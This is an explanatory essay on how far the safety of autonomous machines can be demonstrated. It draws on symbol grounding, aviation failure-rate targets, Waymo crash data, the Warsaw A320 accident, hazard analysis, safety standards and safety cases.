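In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the philosophical version of this difficulty by asking how the symbols in a formal system could mean anything to the system itself when its rules operate only on their shapes. He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads to more characters, so a learner who knows no Chinese never learns what they stand for.

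The delivery robot's planner is in the learner's position. Its rules connect "clear" to "drive" and "occupied" to "stop". If an engineer replaced "clear" and "occupied" with X17 and X18 throughout, every proof would still be valid. Only the detector connects these symbols to the corridor. Harper observed that researchers in symbolic AI had treated this connection as an implementation detail. He also warned that behaviour-based designers would face the grounding problem too if they gave their modules variables that described the surroundings.

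Harnad asked what gives a symbol meaning for the machine. An engineer does not have to solve the whole of that problem, because safety requires only that "clear" reliably coincides with an empty path. A light beam across a factory gate can do that without understanding anything, but no instrument that simple can track "a child who may run into the road".

Harnad proposed grounding basic symbols in the ability to recognise the things they name from sensory input, and building other symbols by combining the basic ones. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes could then identify a zebra from the description "a horse with stripes". He suggested neural networks as a natural way to learn the basic categories. Robots that pair a learned detector with a symbolic planner take much the same approach, but Ladkin's objection to trained networks then applies to the most important words in the rules.

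### What a partial proof is worth

The proof of the planner is still useful. If the planner's rules depend on 40 yes-or-no conditions, there are about a trillion combinations, and testing them all at 1,000 a second would take about 35 years. A proof rules out a whole class of error across every combination, including the unlucky timings that ground tests of the Remote Agent never produced.

A proof that the planner never drives against its own beliefs also lets engineers spend their testing time on the detector. To be 95% confident that the detector misses fewer than one person in 10,000, they need about 30,000 occupied crossings without a miss, which would take one robot 300 days. They can shorten this by replaying recordings from many robots through the detector alone, provided the recordings resemble what the robots will meet. After an accident, investigators can start by checking the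 detector's reading rather than the planner's rules.

This benefit depends on someone writing down the assumptions and checking them. EUROCONTROL's specialists had predicted trouble with the TCAS reversal logic, and Europe monitored flights for it from 2001 to 2005. The monitoring found pilots and software working against each other in real encounters, and programmes elsewhere found the same problem whenever they checked for it. This monitoring was the kind of attempted refutation Harper had asked for, and it tested an assumption that checking the code against its specification could not have exposed.

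## How much safety can be demonstrated in an open environment?

Europe monitored TCAS for four years and confirmed a flaw that might have caused a collision about once every four years. Aircraft makers have to rule out much rarer failures before an aircraft carries its first passenger, by showing that each system failure that could destroy the aircraft will occur less than once in a billion flying hours.

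### One failure in a billion hours

Harper found the reasoning behind this figure in guidance from Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities. Large aircraft had about one fatal accident per million flying hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. A new type of aircraft might have around 100 system failures that could each cause an accident. If it is to be no more dangerous than the types already in service, each failure can have only a hundredth of that tenth:

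(1 / 1,000,000) × (1 / 10) × (1 / 100) = 1 / 1,000,000,000 per flying hour.

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives the same standard in words, requiring that the failure not be expected in the lifetime of all aircraft of one type. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, accumulates 90 million hours. A failure that occurs once in a billion hours has about a 9% chance of ever happening in that fleet.

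The other nine-tenths of accidents came from human error, severe weather and similar causes. Harper pointed out that the calculation therefore assumes a human pilot, who handles everything outside the aircraft while the systems carry out the pilot's commands. This was reasonable when cockpit controls moved hydraulic machinery through mechanical linkages. But an automatic system that generates its own commands can make mistakes that once only a pilot or air traffic controller could make, and the calculation leaves those mistakes out.

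A machine that replaces the pilot needs a new calculation, and nobody knows what numbers to put into it. If the machine is responsible for every cause of accidents and there are still 100 ways to fail, each can occur at most once in 100 million hours, which is ten times more lenient. But the list now has to include everything the machine might meet, and if it has 10,000 entries, each can occur at most once in 10 billion hours. *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Harper and Caleb-Solly, 2021) raises this problem for all autonomous machines. If engineers omit a hazard from the list, the targets they set for the rest will be too lenient.

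### What testing can prove

If a machine fails at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, engineers need a failure-free run so long that a machine with rate λ would complete it only 5% of the time. This gives

T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 1,000 machines running non-stop |
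|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342 years |

One failure during the last of these tests would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. Changing the software restarts the count, unless engineers can show that the change does not affect safety. The test conditions also have to match those in service.

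Simulation accumulates test hours much faster than physical testing, but Harper and Caleb-Solly explain that it cannot settle whether a system is safe. If an event never occurs in a simulator, engineers cannot tell whether the event is rare or the simulator is unable to produce it. For example, a delivery robot can run for three billion simulated hours without hitting a glass door because the simulated building has no glass doors.

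Aircraft makers meet the target mainly by understanding their designs. Bloomfield and Rushby report that the makers rely on code reviews, automatic code analysis and testing, with very little formal verification. These methods are slow and expensive, but no modern aircraft has crashed because its software failed to meet its safety requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute all the failures to requirements that did not cover some hazard. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the requirements did not cover a fault in a single sensor that measured the wing's angle to the airflow.

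This history supports Harper's view that engineers need a better theory of how a machine should behave in the world. It is less encouraging for learned models, because engineers cannot explain in detail how a trained network works and must instead rely on methods such as random testing and deliberate attempts to provoke failures. Bloomfield and Rushby say these methods give very low confidence.

### The driverless-car record

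The driverless-taxi company Waymo has probably the best published record of a machine acting alone among the public. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports company figures from September 2026 showing that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. These figures imply about 1,026 injury crashes for human drivers and 185 for Waymo. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports that the company claims a larger reduction for serious crashes.

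The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers, using about 50 million Waymo miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The human figure covers about 222 billion miles in the same areas and years, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. The institute also found 81% fewer crashes with injuries, very close to Waymo's own result.

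The main difficulty is deciding which crashes to count. Companies must report minor bumps that an ordinary driver would never mention to the police. In 40% of Waymo's collisions in Phoenix, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour, according to an Arizona news report, *Data*. The IIHS researchers therefore read 736 reports of crashes involving automated vehicles and kept the 22% that they judged a reasonable person would have reported.

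Another team might have kept more of the reports. If the same share applied to Waymo's crashes, keeping twice as many would have doubled its rate to 2.56, still 37% below the human rate. The overall result would hold despite a large error of judgement, because Waymo's advantage would disappear only if the researchers had kept about 70% of the reports.

The overall figure conceals big differences between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The human average also includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a sober and attentive driver would be a harder standard to beat. The institute could not calculate a rate for Waymo's competitors, which do not have to publish the number of miles they drive without a human.

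The record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average drivers do in the same places, but much weaker evidence about deaths. At the US rate of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect about three deaths in 271 million miles of human driving, which is too few for a precise comparison. The cause of a death also matters. The only death in federal data on Waymo from June 2025 to May 2026 was that of a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell and was hit by another vehicle.

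At an average of 20 miles an hour, 271 million miles take 13.6 million hours, less than half of 1% of the three billion hours needed for the aviation target. Society does not demand aviation's level of safety from cars, but it may demand more from a machine than from a human driver. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a judgement that deaths caused by autonomous vehicles are 100 times less tolerable than those caused by human drivers. By comparison, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is about a 5.6-fold improvement.

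A crash record also reveals a hazard only after a crash. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handled construction sites. Federal data showed no Waymo incident in Phoenix related to freeway construction. The company must have had other evidence of the problem, and that evidence was more useful for safety than the clean record.

### Nine seconds at Warsaw

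Harper thought there might be a limit to how safe any autonomous machine could become. A machine may choose a reasonable action and still end up in a dangerous state because of its surroundings. His example was a Lufthansa Airbus A320 that ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw on 14 September 1993. A crew member and a passenger died.

Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) sets out the conditions that had to hold before the aircraft's three braking devices would work:

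| Device | Condition |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers, panels that destroy the wings' lift | at least 6.3 tonnes on each main landing leg, or wheels on both legs turning at a speed equivalent to 72 knots |
| Reverse thrust from the engines | at least 6.3 tonnes on each main landing leg |
| Wheel brakes | wheels on both legs turning fast enough |

The crew had heard warnings of sudden changes in the wind and had added about 20 knots to their approach speed, as the airline's manual allowed. They leaned the aircraft to the right against a crosswind, so the right leg touched first, 770 metres along a flooded runway. The left leg registered contact nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reverse thrust began to work only then, and the wheel brakes about four seconds after that. The aircraft left the 2,800-metre runway at 72 knots (133 km/h) and hit an embankment.

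Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, estimated that at 152 knots the wings were still carrying about 51.5 of the aircraft's 58.8 tonnes. This left about 7.3 tonnes on the wheels, but the spoilers needed 12.6 tonnes across the two main legs to open, and opening them was what would have put more weight on the wheels. The spoilers could also have opened if the wheels had been turning fast enough, but they were not, because the tyres were sliding on a layer of water.

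Harper concluded that the design had no flaw. He argued that braking while the weight was uneven might have made the aircraft swerve off the side of the runway, so the delay was correct. He blamed air traffic control for giving the pilots the wrong wind information. He acknowledged that his account came partly from memory and invited corrections. The accident report corrects it on several points.

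The wheel brakes depended on the speed of the wheels, not on the weight on each leg. Harper's point about swerving does not explain the delay to the spoilers either, because they open on both wings. A better justification for the weight condition is that deploying spoilers or reverse thrust in the air can be disastrous. In 1991, a Lauda Air Boeing 767 broke up over Thailand after reverse thrust deployed on one engine in flight, killing all 223 people on board.

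The tower's wind data were out of date, but the pilots' own display showed a tailwind well above the 10-knot limit, and the pilots discussed the changing wind without acting on it. The investigators named the crew's decisions as the cause. Harper cleared the braking logic of blame, but the investigators said the design had limited the crew's use of the brakes, and they recommended that Airbus study an emergency override for the spoilers and reverse thrust.

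Leyman calculated how far the aircraft would have travelled along the runway before stopping if conditions had been different. He took the available length as 2,830 metres:

| Change | Distance to stop |
|---|---|
| None | about 3,160 m |
| Spoilers and brakes work once one main leg and the nose leg are down | 2,745 m |
| Speed over the start of the runway no more than 20 knots above normal | 2,700 m |
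| No sliding on water, so the brakes also start on time | about 2,350 m |
| Speed and tailwind both within the airline's limits, so the brakes also start on time | 2,225 m |

Any one of these changes would have kept the aircraft on the runway, so Leyman did not think it useful to single out one cause. The first change was realistic, since Airbus used that logic on its A330 and A340, but it would have left only 85 metres to spare.

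At Warsaw, the system followed its rules, but those rules assumed that an aircraft on the runway would soon have weight on both main landing gear legs or fast-turning wheels. The accident is therefore a poor example of a correct decision failing because of the environment. TCAS had a similar fault, because its rules assumed that pilots would follow its advice.

The accident better supports Harper's more modest point that engineers should work out how large a disturbance a design can tolerate. Leyman did this for the A320. With the wings level, its logic worked at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Lufthansa allowed its pilots to add 20 knots, which left a margin of three knots in gusty weather. Airbus allowed 15, which left eight. At Warsaw the aircraft was about 29 knots too fast when it was 50 feet up.

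Harper hoped that proofs of stability would give such limits for behaviour-based machines. Engineers could then combine a limit with records of how often larger disturbances occur. Suppose gusts beyond the limit cause one accident in a million landings, and internal faults cause one in 10 million. Making the internal faults 100 times rarer would reduce the total risk by only 9%. Harper suggested that it may not be worth reducing the risk from internal failures below about a tenth of the risk from the environment.

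But that risk can be reduced by changing the design or the operating rules. Airbus could widen the margin by changing the logic, and an airline can forbid landings in strong tailwinds. The pilots at Warsaw could also have climbed away and tried again. Such a calculation therefore gives the limit only for one design under one set of operating rules.

### A survey of everything in the café

Engineers can calculate such limits only for disturbances they have thought of. *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) describes a method, which Harper later helped to develop, for finding disturbances they have missed. The team had begun with a standard hazard analysis of a robot waiter, in which engineers use a list of guide words, such as "late" or "omitted", to ask how each function could fail. The words helped the team find many internal errors but did not lead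 them to consider things in the café that were unrelated to serving drinks.

Dogramadzi and colleagues therefore distinguished mission tasks, such as carrying a glass to a table, from non-mission tasks, such as going round a sleeping dog, which a robot must do simply to exist safely where it works. They suspected that non-mission tasks make up most of what an autonomous robot has to do. A driverless train on a closed track avoids most of them because its operators keep everything else off the track.

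The new method uses guide words for the surroundings instead. They fall into three groups, shown here with examples for the delivery robot:

| Group | Guide words | Examples in a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Background features | terrain areas, surfaces and features; ambient conditions; anything else | a wet floor, a ramp, low sun through a window |
| Objects that do not act with a purpose | points, lines, surfaces and solid objects, which may be fixed, movable or moving | a cable across the corridor, a glass door, a rolling trolley |
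| Agents | automatic machines, other robots, animals, people | lift doors, a cleaning robot, a guide dog, a child |

For each item, the analysts ask how the robot might interact with it, how the interaction could go wrong, what the consequences would be and what could prevent them. For spilled liquid or broken glass on the café floor, the team noted that the robot could slip and fall over. They proposed that it travel slowly and have a sensor to detect irregularities in the floor.

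The team sorted objects by shape if they do not act with a purpose, to reflect how a robot might perceive them through its sensors. This also lets the team argue that the categories cover every such object, since each one resembles a point, line, surface or solid. But analysts may still miss dangerous things within a category. Under "people", they might list patients and nurses but forget a child hiding under a bed.

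Combinations are a further problem because accidents often involve several things at once, and the method's 15 basic guide words form 105 pairs and 455 groups of three. Uber's test car, for example, killed a woman who was pushing an object across a road in the dark. Harper and Caleb-Solly accept that the number of combinations may limit the method and that nobody has proved the list of guide words complete. The existing formal classifications they reviewed did not have all the properties they needed for a proof. Most people who had tried the method in workshops were robotics researchers and students, not safety engineers.

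Even an incomplete survey of hazards is useful, because each hazard can become a test scenario and developers of learned models can use the list to decide what their training data must include. If a robot's training images contain no guide dogs, its developers should not assume that it will recognise one.

Harper and Caleb-Solly also see the survey as support for a legal argument. British law requires companies to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". A company can defend itself by showing that nobody could have foreseen the harm, that no further precaution was reasonably practicable, or that the harm was outside its responsibility. A systematic search for hazards supports the first defence. This approach avoids the need to demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, but society might still not accept the remaining risk. Harper and Caleb-Solly leave it to legislators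 to decide whether that risk is acceptable.

### Standards for rules and for networks

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, combines a numerical target with requirements for how engineers work. It has four safety integrity levels. For a system in continuous use, level 1 allows up to one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and level 4 allows fewer than one in 100 million. By the earlier formula, demonstrating the level 1 rate would take 300,000 failure-free test hours, and demonstrating the level 4 rate would take 300 million. At the higher levels the standard therefore depends heavily on methods for designing and checking software.

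Those methods suit written rules much better than trained networks, for the reasons Ladkin gave when he objected to learned models. The 2010 edition also advises against using AI to correct faults at levels 2 to 4, with no exception for rule-based AI. A symbolic program can still qualify if engineers treat and verify it as ordinary software.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, addresses learned components. As a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements. It sorts AI technologies into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for class I. They are not enough for class II, but engineers can find other ways to show the necessary properties. No known method is enough for class III. A small set of readable rules would probably belong in class I, and a trained network in class II at best.

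Ladkin argues that the report's description of AI systems omits an important kind. The report describes systems in which a conventional algorithm queries a learned model that stores knowledge, then produces an output such as a prediction. Ladkin calls this model an oracle. The algorithm contains little knowledge of the system's purpose, so engineers can often assess the algorithm by the existing standards.

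Ladkin's counterexample is adaptive control, in which a neural network helps to fly an aircraft. In 1989, a DC-10 lost all its flight controls, and its crew steered it to Sioux City by varying the thrust of the engines. NASA later built a system that let the pilots of a similar aircraft, an MD-11, use their normal controls while a neural network converted their inputs into changes in thrust. According to Ladkin, the network also kept learning during flight. It sent commands to the engines with no conventional algorithm in between, and a wrong command could cause a crash.

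A defender of TR 5469 could reply that a prediction is only one example of an output, as Ladkin acknowledges. The report's statement that the algorithm plays no safety role of its own is harder to reconcile with a controller. If Ladkin is right, the guidance fits systems that advise and diagnose better than systems that drive machinery. Harper made the same distinction between two kinds of AI and thought the kind that drives machinery was more dangerous.

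Ladkin suggests judging a model by its accuracy and traceability, meaning whether it can give the reasoning behind an answer. A network that reads medical scans could list the organs it had identified and the areas it had flagged, and a doctor could check them. Nobody would have time to make such checks on a network that commands an engine ten times a second.

ISO and IEC planned to follow the report with a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which can set requirements. Road vehicles have had separate AI guidance, ISO/PAS 8800, since December 2024.

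European law will be stricter than this guidance once the EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation takes effect, which is due on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can certify many machines themselves, but an independent body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within a defined task and area of movement, and people must be able to correct them at any time. If software performs a safety function, the machine must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must ensure that the data are kept for a year.

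The wording is open to dispute for networks that learn in the factory and never change afterwards. "Self-evolving" could be read to cover only machines that continue to learn in service, like NASA's aircraft. On that reading, a manufacturer could avoid the independent assessment by freezing the network, although a frozen network is no easier to inspect.

The requirement for independent assessment applies only to learning systems that perform a safety function. If a learned model steers the delivery robot and a hand-written guard stops it near people, the guard performs the safety function. The manufacturer therefore has a legal as well as a technical reason to write the guard by hand.

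### An argument that an assessor can attack

A standard written for machinery in general cannot list everything that might go wrong in one hospital, so the developer of the delivery robot has to argue for the robot's safety there in a safety case. The main claim might be that the robot is acceptably safe in the hospital's corridors. Supporting claims would be that its guard can stop it in time, that its sensors detect people and that the floors are dry enough for its brakes. Each supporting claim needs evidence, and the developer must also justify inferring the main claim from them.

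Ibrahim Habli and colleagues at the University of York proposed a general structure for AI safety cases in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case considers safety together with other ethical questions, such as privacy and who bears the risks. An integrated case connects the ethical, social and technical arguments. A grounded case follows established safety practice, which includes considering the setting in which people use the system.

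The structure is layered, with an ethical argument at the top about whether the benefits justify the risks for the people affected. Below it, an argument about the whole machine covers its surroundings, its hazards and its behaviour in conditions it was not designed for. A further argument covers each learned component, from the safety requirements and training data to testing and use. If the robot's detector misses people in wheelchairs, the component argument should show that the training data contained too few of them. The argument about the machine should show whether the guard can compensate, and the ethical argument should address why wheelchair users face a higher risk than everyone else.

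This is a clear improvement on test scores presented on their own, because a reader can see which claim each test supports. But organizing the evidence well does not make it stronger. If tests show only that the detector misses fewer than one person in 10,000, a well-structured argument cannot show that it misses fewer than one in a billion.

Bloomfield and Rushby helped to pioneer safety cases and favour them, but worry about how people use them. They argue that AI assurance can fail by addressing the wrong risks, using methods too weak for the right ones, or explaining its conclusions badly. They also warn that people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it. Their remedy is to attach doubts, called defeaters, to any part of the argument. One defeater for the delivery robot would be "the range-finder does not detect glass". The developer must refute it or openly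 accept the remaining risk.

They separate how safe a system is from how confident an assessor can be in that judgement. The second can matter more. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that a machine fails once in a billion hours, but thinks it could fail once in a million hours if the argument is wrong. The expected rate is then

0.95 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.05 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour,

which is about 50 times the aviation target. Almost all of this comes from the 5% of doubt. Making the machine more reliable would hardly change the result, while a better argument could improve it a great deal.

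Bloomfield and Rushby see no good way to remove doubt about learned components by testing alone. They say the field lacks theories that lead "from something measured to something useful", such as from a score on 10,000 images to a failure rate on a street. They recommend surrounding the component with guards that engineers can show to be safe, or pairing it with a second, independently developed component. A second component probably makes the system safer, but they caution that nobody can say by how much, because the two may fail together.

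### Which kind of AI gains?

Three billion hours of testing is as impractical for a rule-based planner as for a neural network. However, engineers can supplement tests of written rules and simple behaviour modules by reading the code, checking every combination of inputs and, in some cases, proving how large a disturbance the machine can withstand. This is a strong reason to choose a design that people can inspect for a component that must almost never fail, such as a runtime guard, and both IEC 61508 and the Machinery Regulation encourage manufacturers to do so.

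The advantage is smaller for the machine as a whole. In aviation's experience, well-checked software meets its requirements, and accidents come from hazards the requirements missed. The braking logic at Warsaw consisted of a few rules anyone could read, and they still left an aircraft without brakes for nine seconds. Engineers would not learn about the cable, the guide dog or the child under the bed by replacing a neural network with readable rules.

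Learned models may handle unforeseen objects better than symbolic or behaviour-based systems do, because a network trained on millions of street scenes can respond sensibly to an object for which no engineer wrote a rule. Waymo's cars rely heavily on learned models, and no car controlled purely by symbolic rules or behaviour modules has a comparable record in city traffic. Waymo's record justifies confidence in injury rates that a fleet can measure within a few years. For failures too rare to appear in that record, engineers have to base the safety case on the parts of the machine they can analyse and on how thoroughly they have searched its surroundings for hazards.
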